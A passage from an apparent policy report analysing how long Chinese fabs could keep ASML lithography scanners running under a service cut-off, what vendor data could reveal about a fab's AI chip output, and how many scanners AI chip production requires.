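Real fleets are more complicated, mostly in ways that shorten these times. A scanner has many vital modules, and the fleet starts to shrink when spares of any one kind run out. The company might have 100 spare laser chambers but only ten of some other module that fails once a decade in each scanner. A fleet of 100 scanners would have ten such failures a year, using up those spares in the first year. Failures also become more common as machines age. The model, like the availability formula, also counts a badly calibrated scanner as working.

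### Stockpiles and cannibalisation

Chinese fabs had plenty of warning. Rochefort (2026) reported in *Les ventes d'ASML en Chine bondissent de 109 %* that ASML's sales in China more than doubled in a single quarter of 2026. Huxiu puts China's share of machine sales in the third quarter at 23 per cent, up nine percentage points.

This may not be stockpiling ahead of the MATCH Act, though it looks like it. ASML still expected China to provide only about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, well below the year before, and Fouquet attributed the strong demand to new fabs being built. Fedasiuk and Torres write in the American Enterprise Institute report that China is already stockpiling and refurbishing immersion scanners and will probably do more of both. Machine sales figures don't show how many laser chambers or wafer stages are in Chinese warehouses, and the model depends on those numbers.

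A fab could also take parts from one scanner to repair another. This helps when different parts fail in different machines. For example, technicians could combine a scanner that has a failed laser but a good wafer stage with one that has the reverse problem. It adds nothing in the model above, where every stopped scanner lacks the same working module. If the 0.5 failures a year were split evenly between two kinds of module, perfect swapping would double the halving time to about 2.8 years. With four kinds, it would be about 5.5 years.

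China's immersion scanners are well suited to cannibalisation because most of them belong to one series. But an engineer who moves a stage or an optical element from one scanner to another has to recalibrate the machine that receives it. Cannibalisation therefore depends on the recalibration skill that the one-year forecast assumes Chinese fabs lack.

### Local engineers and unauthorised parts

Most of the engineers are already in China, and Chinese fabs are building up their own maintenance operations faster than before, according to 快科技. ChinaTalk acknowledges in a footnote that ASML requires applicants for a field engineer's job to have legal authorisation to use technology controlled by US export rules, which could exclude some Chinese citizens. It doubts that this matters much, since probably few Mandarin-speaking foreigners apply to repair scanners in Shanghai. If that is wrong, more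 of the difficult work depends on people who would leave.

Huxiu also lists Nikon, Canon and Chinese toolmakers as having some ability to repair scanners. Nikon and Canon are Japanese, so they would be unavailable if Japan joined a cut-off.

The best evidence that outsiders can work on ASML's scanners comes from upgrades. Export rules forbid ASML to improve the alignment accuracy of certain scanners in China, or to raise their output by more than one per cent, and some fabs have reportedly had others do the work. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, which relies on the Financial Times, describes fabs fitting better wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control systems to machines in the NXT series. According to the technology site Fudzilla, the fabs bought the components abroad and third-party engineers installed them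 in China. ASML says it obeys the law and doesn't support upgrades beyond what the law permits.

If these reports are right, they are strong evidence against the idea that only ASML can calibrate a scanner. Fitting a new stage and getting better alignment from it is at least as hard as most routine maintenance. But the reports rely on unnamed sources and don't establish how many machines the fabs upgraded or how reliably those machines run. ASML could also still service scanners in China at the time, so a fab that managed an occasional upgrade might still struggle to maintain dozens of scanners without ASML.

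The upgrades also depended on parts from abroad. According to ChinaTalk, unauthorised parts makers are "rampant" in the chip industry, selling parts made from leaked designs. A leaked design is more useful for making a bracket or a chamber ring than a lens, because making a lens takes much more than the drawing.

The alternative is to smuggle genuine parts. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* points out that smuggling a 180-ton scanner across a border is very different from smuggling a graphics card. Smuggling a laser chamber is much more like smuggling a graphics card, and traders have supplied Russian fabs with scanner parts for years. Fedasiuk and Torres accept that China could import restricted components separately and assemble them, but they would control whole machines first and leave components to later legislation, because building a scanner from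 pieces is so slow. That order makes sense for stopping new scanners, but it leaves component imports open, and those are the most important way around the ban on servicing that they also recommend.

Local repair would make smuggling harder to detect by reducing the number of parts needed. At the model's invented failure rate, China's roughly 343 ASML immersion scanners would need about 170 replacement modules a year without local repair, but only 34 if workshops could fix 80 per cent of failures. Determined smugglers could probably obtain a few dozen modules a year, but Cymer or Gigaphoton would be more likely to notice someone trying to buy 170 laser chambers annually.

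### Chinese lasers

The laser is the part China seems most likely to replace with its own, because scanners steadily use up laser chambers and a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, already makes excimer lasers. ChinaTalk suggests that RSLaser could supply lasers if Cymer and Gigaphoton stopped delivering. It also suggests that the two companies might keep delivering, since the US government would probably enforce the MATCH Act only as strictly as it had to.

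RSLaser's products don't yet look good enough. The company shipped China's first high-power excimer laser in 2018, and it has a 193-nanometre prototype that fires 4,000 pulses a second, according to Tom's Hardware. The prototype is meant for machines that make 90- and 65-nanometre chips, which are generations behind. Lasers in modern immersion scanners typically fire 6,000 pulses a second. At the same energy per pulse, the prototype would deliver a third less light, so each exposure would take longer. Cymer, Gigaphoton and the US-based Coherent together hold more than 80 per cent of the market.

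RSLaser has supplied light sources for older scanners made by Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), a Chinese toolmaker, and Chinese media report that the two are working on one for a 28-nanometre machine. TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* quotes an interviewee named Lin as saying that building a light source is easy, "but having one that works very stably at such high power is difficult". A replacement laser would also have to work with ASML's control software, which ASML would have no reason to adapt. RSLaser might overcome these problems in a few years, but a fab that lost its laser supplies tomorrow would have to rely on its stocks and smuggled chambers in the meantime.

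### Chinese scanners

A fab that can't maintain its ASML scanners could in principle replace them with Chinese-made machines. In July 2026 The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* reported that Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company that had absorbed teams from several lithography start-ups, was leading production. SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT were to receive machines that year, according to a report carried by the stock-exchange operator Euronext.

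The planned output is still small for "mass production". A second report on Euronext puts it at about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, while ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025 alone, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*. If the plans hold, China will have made about 25 by the end of 2027, equal to 7 per cent of its estimated ASML fleet. The Euronext report adds that the Chinese scanner lags behind ASML's in performance and reliability and needs more testing.

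Other figures are a little higher. TNW reports that Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei, expects to make 12 DUV machines by the end of 2026. Aishengna has taken in teams from other start-ups, so its total may include some of the same machines, and adding the two risks double counting. 快科技 reports that SMEE, which announced a 28-nanometre immersion scanner in 2023, also began volume production in 2026, but the report gives little evidence.

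SMIC has tested Yuliangsheng's scanner. It was designed for 28-nanometre chips, but SMIC used multi-patterning to make 7-nanometre-class chips with it. Sources cited by TrendForce think it could in theory reach 5 nanometres, with far fewer working chips. A test of this kind shows that a scanner can print the pattern, but not that it can do so thousands of times a day for years, which would determine how useful the machine is to a fab that had lost ASML.

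These scanners don't end the dependence on foreign suppliers either. Yuliangsheng's machines use Zeiss lenses, and HotHardware reports that China's new scanners need critical components from abroad, especially Japan. They would also need photoresist. Four Japanese companies hold 72.5 per cent of the market for 193-nanometre photoresist, and Chinese suppliers have under 1 per cent of the immersion market, according to Tom's Hardware. The chairman of one Chinese supplier expects mass production of the most advanced resists to take another five years.

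Even mediocre Chinese scanners could help a fab keep running after a cut-off. HotHardware suggests they might be good enough for memory and support chips. Fabs could use them for the easier work, keep their best ASML machines for AI chips and strip the others for parts. The Chinese companies that make lasers, stages and sensors for the new scanners would also be learning to make parts that ASML's scanners need.

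The most useful forecast comes from the Swiss bank UBS, whose analysts expect China to manufacture immersion scanners in high volume within two to five years, which from September 2026 means between 2028 and 2031. They don't expect China to match ASML's EUV machines this decade. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* also gives the EUV timeframe as "within a decade", which would extend it to about 2036.

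UBS compared patents on light sources and lasers, and placed China roughly where ASML stood in 2004, fifteen years before ASML mass-produced EUV scanners. At ASML's pace, China would mass-produce them in about 2041. China may well be quicker, since ASML has already proved that EUV works and some of its former engineers are now helping China. But patents are better evidence of what a company has invented than of how reliably its machines run. UBS's estimate for immersion scanners is therefore a reasonable guide to when China could make them in quantity, but a weaker one to when fabs would trust them with their most demanding layers.

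Chinese EUV is still at the prototype stage. According to Tom's Hardware, a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 in ASML's production machines, so each exposure would take six times as long, other things being equal. A second team, led by a former ASML employee, converts 3.42 per cent of its laser's energy into usable light, while a commercial machine would need about 5.5 per cent. A reverse-engineered prototype built around a Cymer light source has produced no chips. The Chinese government wants chips from a domestic EUV machine by 2028, though people involved reportedly think 2030 is more realistic. A few working chips by then would be consistent with UBS's forecast, which is for a machine that could compete with ASML's.

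### How the answer differs by machine

EUV scanners would probably fail first. Their droplet generators and collectors need regular replacement, only one company makes them, and few used scanners are available to strip for parts. A fab with a large stock of both might last a year or more, but output could start to fall within months. This matters mostly for fabs outside China. The US suspects that one EUV scanner reached China. ASML denies this, according to Gore-Langton (2026) in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, and Gilli and colleagues point out that nobody has published any evidence. If such a machine exists, its owners have no legal source of parts and no other EUV scanners to strip for them.

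How long immersion scanners would last is harder to predict. A gradual decline over several years seems more likely than a complete stop within one, because China has hundreds of similar machines, experienced engineers, a grey market in parts and some chance of making its own laser chambers. The first year would be the most uncertain. If people outside the vendors can do the specialised calibration, as the reported upgrades suggest, most scanners should keep working through that year. If they can't, the number able to print the finest layers could fall sharply, while the rest continued making simpler chips. A cut-off that began around 2030 would probably do less damage than one in 2027, since by then China may be making immersion scanners in volume.

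Etching and deposition machines could probably run for many years without their original vendors, though with somewhat lower yields. Their parts are easier to copy, YMTC has managed without its American vendors, and Chinese toolmakers are strongest in these machines. According to ChinaTalk, the Chinese versions might process fewer wafers an hour, and Chinese companies probably couldn't make enough to replace Tokyo Electron's whole fleet overnight. But if the old machines wear out gradually, a fab can replace them one at a time, though it will have to readjust its process for each new model.

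## What could vendors reveal about what a fab produces?

A vendor that still works in a fab knows a good deal about the fab's machines but much less about its chips. Fouquet warned that ASML would lose its accurate knowledge of its machines in China if it stopped servicing them, 王 reported. The warning supported his case against a ban, but it is hard to dispute, because an engineer who repairs a scanner has to know how hard the fab has used it, which faults it has had and which parts are in it.

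Checking a limit on AI chips requires knowing how many wafers the fab finishes and how many of them carry AI chips. Fouquet did not claim to know either number.

### Where the information comes from

| Source | What it shows | Who holds it now | How a fab could withhold or falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine logs | Wafers exposed, laser pulses fired, faults, settings | The fab; the vendor's engineers read what a repair requires | Edit or delete records, reset counters, stop engineers copying files |
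| Remote diagnostics | Whether a machine is running and how its parts are ageing | The vendor and the fab, if the machine is connected | Disconnect the machine or filter the data |
| Engineers' visits | Which machines are present and busy, and what is new | The vendor, in work orders; the engineers themselves | Escort engineers, screen off areas, use its own technicians |
| Parts orders | Roughly how hard the fab uses its machines | The vendor, its suppliers and customs | Stockpile, repair old parts, buy elsewhere, pass parts to another fab |
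| Consumable deliveries | Roughly how much the whole fab processes | Chemical and gas suppliers | Stockpile, or split orders among many suppliers |
| Software requests | Which machines the fab wants to improve, and sometimes why | The vendor | Keep the old version or use unauthorised software |

Machine logs are the most direct evidence of what a fab produces. A scanner counts wafers and laser pulses to control the exposure and schedule maintenance, so the numbers an inspector would want already exist. But fabs guard them closely. *Breaking Point* (2026), a conference summary from the chip industry's trade association, SEMI, lists machine data and engineering logs among the most sensitive information in modern industry, alongside the settings for each manufacturing step. Anyone who saw all those settings could work out how many layers a chip has and roughly how advanced the process is.

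Vendors can collect some of this information without visiting. ASML began looking in 1999 for a way to connect to its machines remotely and introduced one to customers in 2005 or 2006, according to SEMI's *Jurgen Zijlstra*, a profile of one of the ASML employees involved. Specialists can also watch a repair from another country. In March 2020, an engineer at a customer's site used an augmented-reality headset to show remote colleagues the work, according to ASML's *Augmented reality to the rescue during the coronavirus pandemic*.

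A remote connection works only while the fab allows it, and fabs have reasons to restrict it that are unrelated to arms control. In SEMI's *Securing Fab Data* (2026), speakers from NY CREATES, which runs a chip research complex in Albany, warn that vendors often have more access than they need and that fabs often can't see what vendors do with it. They advise fabs to map where their data goes and cut unnecessary access. Some fabs may also fear sabotage. *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* (Baazil and Koc, 2025), a Dutch book about ASML, reports that ASML employees told Dutch officials they could stop EUV scanners remotely if China invaded Taiwan. A Chinese fab manager who read that might well cut off vendors' remote access.

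Engineers on site learn things that no log contains. ASML plans maintenance around its customers' production schedules, according to its *Customer support*, so it has some idea of when a fab is busiest and which machines the fab can least spare. An engineer who visits every day would also notice a new production line next door. The engineer can't easily see what the fab is making, because wafers travel between machines in closed carriers and the finished circuits look like coloured foil to the naked eye.

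Orders for parts identify the buyer and the product but not the purpose. The Dutch current-affairs programme Nieuwsuur (2025) asked ASML about deliveries in 2024 to five Chinese customers that, according to the programme's research, had ties to the defence industry. It asked whether ASML knew of those ties and whether a lithography machine needed the delivered products to work. An inspector with a list of deliveries would have to ask similar questions.

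Software requests are less regular, but they can reveal what a fab is trying to make. A fab that asks for help aligning layers more precisely is probably trying to print finer patterns. If it stops asking, it may have given up or found someone else to do the work.

### From laser chambers to finished wafers

Laser chambers are a good part to count, because they wear out with use and a busy fab can't avoid replacing them. The estimate needs two divisions:

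exposures = pulses a chamber lasts / pulses per wafer exposure

finished wafers = exposures / exposures per finished wafer

An exposure here means one pass of a whole wafer through the scanner.

Laser makers publish how long their chambers last. Cymer serviced its earlier immersion lasers every 30 billion pulses, or every seven or eight months at high-volume fabs, and a redesigned chamber raised the interval to 40 billion (Cymer 2017). Tsushima reports that new electrodes extended chamber life from 60 to 70 billion pulses in a laser from Gigaphoton, Cymer's Japanese competitor.

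The number of pulses per exposure can be estimated from the number of exposures a scanner makes. The American Enterprise Institute report puts an immersion scanner's maximum at 2.4 million exposures a year, or 1.5 million in seven and a half months. If Cymer's customers had reached that maximum, 30 billion pulses would have meant 20,000 per exposure. Real scanners make fewer exposures, which raises the figure to 30,000 at two-thirds of the maximum and 40,000 at half.

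The laser's speed provides a check on this. Conventional immersion lasers fire at most 6,000 pulses a second, according to Wakana, and a scanner that processes 330 wafers an hour spends just under 11 seconds on each. A laser firing continuously could therefore fire at most about 65,000 pulses per wafer. The laser pauses while the scanner moves from one part of the wafer to the next, so 20,000 to 40,000 pulses is plausible.

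A finished 7-nanometre wafer needs around 100 exposures, but those made on simpler scanners do not wear an immersion scanner's laser. The high estimate below is based on a guess that half the exposures are made on simpler scanners.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulses a chamber lasts | 30 billion | 40 billion | 70 billion |
| Pulses per exposure | 40,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Exposures per chamber | 750,000 | 1.33 million | 3.5 million |
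| Immersion exposures per finished wafer | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Finished wafers per chamber | 7,500 | 13,300 | 70,000 |

One worn-out chamber therefore represents roughly 13,000 finished wafers, but the true number could be anywhere from about half to five times that. This range is too wide to justify accusing anyone of breaking an agreement.

Better information would narrow the range. Someone who knew that the fab used Cymer's 40-billion-pulse chambers could reduce it to between 10,000 and 40,000 wafers. If they also learned from the scanner's log that each exposure took 30,000 pulses, the range would shrink to about 13,000 to 27,000. The remaining uncertainty is about which layers the fab prints on which scanners, and only the fab can settle that. But a vendor with access to the log could read off the number of exposures directly, so counting chambers is mainly useful for checking whether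 the log has been falsified.

Several smaller errors would remain. Cymer's XLR lasers have two chambers, so an analyst who took an order for two chambers as two rounds of servicing would double the estimated output. The estimate would also be off because some layers need more light than others, and because fabs expose test wafers and redo exposures that went wrong. Finally, an operator who was short of chambers, or wanted the fab to look less busy, could run each chamber past its rated life and accept a poorer beam.

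Chamber orders also can't reveal a short burst of production, because a 40-billion-pulse chamber lasts about ten months at the rate implied by Cymer's figures. Laser gas gives a finer measure because it is refilled more often. A Cymer system described by Silicon Semiconductor extended the interval between refills from 100 million pulses to 2 billion, or from about 18 hours to about 15 days in a busy fab. Each 2-billion-pulse refill corresponds to roughly 670 finished wafers under the middle assumptions. But fabs can store gas and buy it from several companies, so a delivery record wouldn't show when each refill took place.

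Comparing orders for different parts makes cheating harder. Tsushima gives a life of 110 billion pulses for the module that narrows the range of wavelengths in the Gigaphoton laser's beam. Chambers last 70 billion, so a fab should change chambers 11 times for every seven changes of this module. A fab that ordered the modules at the normal rate but hardly any chambers would probably be getting chambers elsewhere.

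Third-party parts are the biggest problem for this method. If local workshops could restore 80 per cent of worn chambers, the laser maker would receive a fifth of the usual orders, and an analyst relying on those orders would estimate the fab's output at a fifth of the real figure. Stockpiling causes the opposite error, because a fab that buys two years' supply at once looks twice as busy as it is. Export controls give Chinese fabs strong reasons to do both, so parts orders would be better evidence under an agreement that fabs expected to last.

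### AI chips or phone chips?

Even a perfect count of exposures would not reveal how many AI chips a fab made, because the same machines also print other chips. If a fab finished 13,300 wafers, all of them might carry phone processors.

If all 13,300 wafers carried AI chips, the number of working chips would depend on the yield, which the vendor doesn't know. About 60 dies of the largest size fit on a wafer, so the wafers would hold about 800,000 dies. About 160,000 of them would work at a yield of 20 per cent, and about 480,000 at 60 per cent.

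Some machines hold information about the size of a chip. A scanner stores the size of the rectangle it exposes each time, but this is a poor guide to die size, because a fab can fit several phone processors into a rectangle as large as one big AI die. Inspection machines are more promising because many of them find defects by comparing neighbouring dies, which requires data on where each die begins and ends. KLA, the main maker of these machines, might therefore be better placed than ASML to notice that a fab had switched to very large dies. But KLA stopped servicing China's advanced lines in 2022, and a large die could still be an ordinary server processor. AI dies are much easier to tell apart from server processors at the packaging plant, where workers mount an AI die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory.

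Exposure counts are better suited to establishing the most wafers a fab could have produced. If a fab declares 10,000 finished wafers a month but its scanners have made enough exposures for 15,000, it would have to explain the difference, whatever chips the wafers carry. An agreement that capped all advanced wafers could use the counts directly, while one that capped only AI chips could use them to establish the most AI chips a fab might have made.

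### Could parts orders expose an undeclared fab?

A secret fab is unlikely to order parts under its own name. It would more likely get them from a declared fab that ordered more than it needed.

Suppose a declared fab has 50 immersion scanners and each needs new chambers every ten months, so the fab makes 60 changes a year. A hidden plant with five scanners would add another six. If chambers failed at random, the yearly total would vary by about eight anyway, so nobody would notice six more. Chambers wear out more predictably than that, but a 10 per cent increase could just as easily come from higher demand for the declared fab's chips.

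Five scanners are enough to make AI chips in significant numbers. At two-thirds of their theoretical maximum, they could finish about 80,000 wafers a year. With 60 large dies on each wafer and a yield of only 20 per cent, that is nearly a million working dies. By comparison, the highest estimate of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 was 800,000, although some AI chips use two dies.

Examining old parts would work better than counting orders for new ones. A vendor could require the return of each worn chamber, identified by serial number, before shipping another. It would then compare the chamber's wear with the pulse count of the scanner that supposedly used it. Chambers from the hidden plant would show wear from billions of pulses that no declared scanner had fired. To account for them, the declared fab would have to overstate how much its own scanners had run, and then explain where the extra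 wafers had gone.

This only catches a hidden plant that gets its parts through the vendor. The Dutch trade publication Bits&Chips, defending ASML's deliveries to China, remarks that "other suppliers exist". The plant could also run on stockpiled parts for years, or use Chinese-made scanners that no foreign company has ever serviced. Ordinary-looking orders are therefore poor evidence that no secret fab exists. A strange order is still worth following up, for instance when an unknown trading company in Hong Kong asks Gigaphoton for 20 laser chambers.

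A secret fab also needs machines before it needs parts, so knowing where every scanner is would be a more basic safeguard. In 2026, ASML had to show that it could locate every EUV scanner.

### The missing EUV scanner

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's leaders he was worried that an EUV scanner had reached China. ASML rejected the idea, according to NL Times' *US commerce secretary raises concerns over reports ASML machine reached China* (2026). ASML ought to be better able than other vendors to account for its EUV scanners, because there are only a few hundred of them.

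The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that ASML told US officials it knew the exact location of all 340 EUV machines it had produced, that 26 were out of service and that none was in China. After a meeting with Lutnick in April, ASML had written a document saying that it automatically detects any "loss of connectivity" in an EUV machine and that customers can't move one without its help, according to TechSpot, a technology news site citing Bloomberg. The company also argues that nobody could move a 180-tonne machine the size of a school bus, let alone run it, without ASML finding out (Gore-Langton). In December, Fouquet told an interviewer that ASML knew the location and running condition of every EUV machine, according to 驱动之家's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026).

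Unnamed American officials told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had sent Chinese customers special transport equipment and other components for EUV systems, but they would not produce it. ASML denies having done so. Some people briefed on the claim told The Economist that it was "unverified" yet "not unfounded". The Dutch government did not publicly take a side. In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament on 10 July that the authorities had no cause to take enforcement action at that point. He would not disclose whether the United States had shared any evidence.

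ASML probably knows where its EUV scanners are. No public evidence suggests otherwise, and many industry experts consulted by The Economist thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had gone to China. The 26 retired machines on the list are the most worth checking, because a machine that is switched off can't send an alert when someone moves it. ASML presumably relies on paperwork and on whoever dismantled those machines to know where they are.

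The episode is a discouraging model for verification, though. ASML could produce a complete list, but nobody independent had checked it, and the company's most important allied government still didn't believe it. Checking a sample wouldn't have settled the matter, because a random tenth of the machines has only a one in ten chance of including the missing one. Inspectors would have to see all 340, which is feasible because only a few companies own them.

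The list also covers whole machines. Some experts who doubted that a scanner had reached China thought components might have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. No company monitors every part of an EUV machine online.

Immersion scanners would be harder still. China alone has about as many ASML immersion scanners as there are EUV scanners in the world. They are easier to run without ASML, and some have probably already had unauthorised upgrades. ASML's claims about constant monitoring were about EUV. Fouquet argued that ASML's knowledge of the machines in Chinese fabs depends on being allowed in to service them.

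### "Eyes and ears"

Baazil and Koc allege that ASML once offered to use this access on Washington's behalf, as Tom's Hardware reports in *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*. In January 2023 the Dutch and US governments agreed to restrict sales of immersion scanners to China from that September, and informally expected ASML to limit its deliveries until then. According to the book, ASML sold more than the governments had agreed, and the Dutch government felt misled. Washington also wanted ASML to stop servicing machines already in China. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, reportedly proposed that the servicing continue and that ASML's engineers report on activity inside their customers' fabs. The phrase "eyes and ears" comes from a senior US official quoted in the book, not from anyone at ASML.

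In its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), ASML calls any reference to such an offer "not only factually incorrect but significantly misleading". It also denies knowingly breaking any agreement with a government, and says it warned the authors in writing before publication that the book was highly inaccurate.

An outsider can't easily judge who is right. Baazil and Koc spoke to more than a hundred people on condition of anonymity, and they write that they never based an important revelation on one side's sources alone. ASML did not cooperate with them. A columnist in Bits&Chips claims that Koc once admitted in private that the US government had deliberately leaked him material for some of his ASML stories. If so, there is reason to ask what the officials wanted, but the material could still be accurate.

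The allegation could do damage even if it is false. A Chinese fab manager can't tell whether the engineer servicing the scanner is sending reports to Washington, and one who has read the book would be sensible to assume so. The fab could keep ASML's staff away from new production lines, clear the logs before each visit and train its own technicians for sensitive work. ASML would then know less about both production and the condition of its machines.

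The engineers would face the greatest danger. Most are Chinese citizens living in China, where the counter-espionage law, widened in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security. An engineer who secretly passed a fab's production figures to a foreign government could go to prison. Few would agree to do it, and it would be wrong for a vendor to ask them.

The damage would also extend to ASML's customers outside China. TSMC, Samsung and Intel compete with one another, and all of them let ASML's engineers into their fabs on the understanding that the engineers will keep what they learn confidential. They would have good reason to worry that ASML might share their information too.

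Secret reports would also be hard to use as evidence in a dispute. A government that used them to accuse a fab would reveal where they came from, and probably lose the source. If it kept the reports secret to protect the source, they would not reassure the other parties to the agreement. This may be acceptable for an intelligence agency, but verification depends on evidence that the parties can show each other.

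### Data the fab agrees to share

The obvious remedy is for vendors to report openly. The fab, the vendor and the governments would agree in advance on a short list of data, which the vendor would send to a neutral body instead of to the US or Dutch government. The fab would see every report before it was sent.

The list of disclosed data could be quite short. For each immersion scanner, it might include the monthly number of exposures and laser pulses, the serial numbers of chambers fitted and removed, and a notice whenever someone moved or disconnected the machine. It would leave out mask patterns, yields and the settings for individual steps, which fabs most want to protect. NY CREATES's advice to classify data by sensitivity and give each vendor only what it needs was meant to protect information, but a fab could also use that classification to decide what it could safely disclose.

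The neutral body would compare these figures with the fab's declaration of its output. It wouldn't need to show the declaration to the vendor, which has no legitimate reason to know how many AI chips a customer makes.

Each side would still worry about tampering. China might suspect ASML of hiding extra information in the reports, so they would have to be in a format that Chinese engineers could read in full. Other governments might suspect the fab of altering the counters. Software in the scanner could sign each reading cryptographically, which would expose later changes but not a counter that had been wrong from the start. Wear on the returned chambers could help reveal a faulty counter. A competitor could also use the monthly totals to work out how busy the fab was. Keeping the reports confidential and delaying them by a few months would reduce that risk, but the delay would also let a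 fab get further with a violation before it was detected.

The hardest question is what engineers should do about things that aren't on the list. Requiring them to report anything suspicious would make them informants again, this time under a treaty, but forbidding them to report anything off the list could oblige an engineer to keep quiet about an undeclared row of scanners. As a compromise, the treaty could require them to report a few specific things, such as an undeclared immersion scanner, and everyone in the fab could be told what those things are. The fab could then keep engineers away from whatever it wanted to hide, but closing off an area they normally visit would look suspicious.

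None of this covers machines that foreign vendors don't service. As Chinese-made immersion scanners come into use, their makers would have to supply the same data. Other governments would then be relying on companies that answer to Beijing, just as China now relies on ASML, which answers to foreign governments.

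## How much would withholding service slow a country's AI development?

A vendor or its government can withhold service in several ways, and some would reduce a fab's output much sooner than others. The slowest to take effect is to refuse upgrades and stop installing new machines. The fab keeps making its current chips but struggles to add capacity or move to a finer process. This step is easy for the vendor to reverse and does little harm to the production of ordinary chips.

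Delaying service visits takes effect faster. Small faults go unrepaired for longer and calibration drifts, so the fab could lose scanner time within weeks or months, though its own technicians would make up some of the loss. But delays are a poor warning, because a vendor can pass them off as a staffing problem, and the targeted government may not know that it is being punished or what it should do about it.

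Withholding spare parts starts to harm a fab when its stock of some vital component runs out. In 2024 Patel and colleagues considered a rule that would let the United States block the sale and service of any machine with American content. They predicted that existing Chinese fabs would be "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months". They favour such a rule and do not explain their six-month estimate. Wear alone would probably take longer to stop a fab.

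### Switching scanners off remotely

The fastest step would be to switch the machines off from abroad. A 2024 Bloomberg report, reprinted in the Taipei Times, says ASML can do this to EUV scanners in Taiwan if China invades. According to two unnamed people, ASML reassured the Dutch government that it had this ability when they met to discuss the threat. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch foreign trade ministry declined to comment. Baazil and Koc repeat the claim in their book, but both covered ASML for Bloomberg, so the accounts may rely on the same sources.

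Nobody has publicly explained how the shut-off works, whether anyone has tested it, or whether a customer could undo it. The report covers only EUV scanners, and there is no public evidence that ASML can also shut off the immersion scanners in Chinese fabs.

Disabling Taiwan's scanners in an invasion would be easier than disabling scanners to enforce an agreement, because TSMC would want its machines disabled before an invader reached them. Its chairman at the time, Mark Liu, said in 2023 that an invasion would leave its factory "non-operable". A chipmaker whose own government was breaking an agreement would want to keep its scanners running, and it could disconnect them before the violation started so that a shutdown command couldn't reach them.

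ASML could get around this by making its scanners depend on software keys that expire. The fab would then have to keep getting new keys or defeat the check. Its engineers would have physical access to the scanner and plenty of time, and some customers already have access to their scanners' systems for routine maintenance. Tampering would still be risky, since ASML would not repair a scanner that the engineers disabled by mistake. But few governments would willingly depend on machines that would stop working if a foreign company withheld new keys, especially when a hacker or a network failure might stop them too.

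### How many scanners do AI chips need?

Even if a cut-off stops most of a country's scanners, the government can still assign the rest to making AI chips, which requires few scanners.

Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, according to the American Enterprise Institute report. If 80 dies fit on a wafer and 30 per cent of them work, each wafer yields 24 working dies and the target takes about 67,000 wafers. At 80 exposures per wafer, that is about 5.3 million exposures. One immersion scanner can make at most 2.4 million exposures a year, so three of China's roughly 343 scanners would be enough.

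Some of these assumptions are too generous. The 2.4 million figure requires a scanner to process 275 wafers an hour without ever stopping. Real scanners wait for wafers, repairs and calibration, so half the maximum is a safer guess. Eighty exposures per wafer is also too few, because the dozen or so most critical layers need several exposures each (multi-patterning). If 12 of the 80 layers needed four exposures each, a wafer would take 116 exposures.

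| Assumptions | Working dies per wafer | Wafers | Exposures per wafer | Exposures per scanner a year | Scanners needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 24 | 67,000 | 80 | 2.4 million | 3 |
| More repeated exposures | 24 | 67,000 | 116 | 2.4 million | 4 |
| Scanners also at half their maximum | 24 | 67,000 | 116 | 1.2 million | 7 |
| Yield also falls to 20% | 16 | 100,000 | 116 | 1.2 million | 10 |
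| Smaller dies, with scanners at half their maximum | 69 | 23,000 | 116 | 1.2 million | 3 |

The last row reflects a change in Huawei's designs. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and about 80 dies of that size fit on a wafer. The newer Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. About 143 of those fit on a wafer. Smaller dies are also less likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly and 30 per cent of the larger dies work, about 48 per cent of the smaller dies made by the same process would work.

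Huawei may need more dies than the target suggests. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, which would take 3 million dies at two per chip, although some of those dies will come from an old stock made by TSMC. Even at the low yield in the table, making 3 million dies would take only 19 scanners, less than 6 per cent of China's fleet. The true number could be lower, because simpler scanners can print some of the layers.

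A government that put AI chips first could therefore lose more than nine-tenths of its immersion scanners before lithography limited its AI chip production. If half the remaining scanners failed every 1.4 years, the fleet would take about six years to shrink from 343 to 19, and the failed machines would provide parts for the rest. An expired software key or another shared fault could still stop all the scanners at once.

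If a country reserved its working scanners for AI chips, it would have fewer chips for phones, cars and telephone networks. It could also run short of the ordinary processors and networking chips that AI data centres need. A government might accept such losses in a war, but it would find them much harder to justify for a modest gain in AI. The American Enterprise Institute report recommends cutting off service partly because China's fleet can make so many AI chips, but that spare capacity would also let China keep making them after most of the fleet had stopped.

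### Other machines and memory

The calculation covers only lithography. A line that finishes 100,000 wafers a year is fairly small and has only two or three machines for some etching, deposition or inspection steps. Losing all the machines for one of those steps would stop the line. The government could take replacements from other fabs, but engineers would have to install them and adjust the process without the help that vendors used to provide.

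Memory currently limits China's AI chip production more than logic dies do. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory will be enough for only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies smuggled or stockpiled. The stockpile should run out in 2026. As long as memory is the bottleneck, a country could lose some of its capacity to make logic dies without making fewer AI chips.

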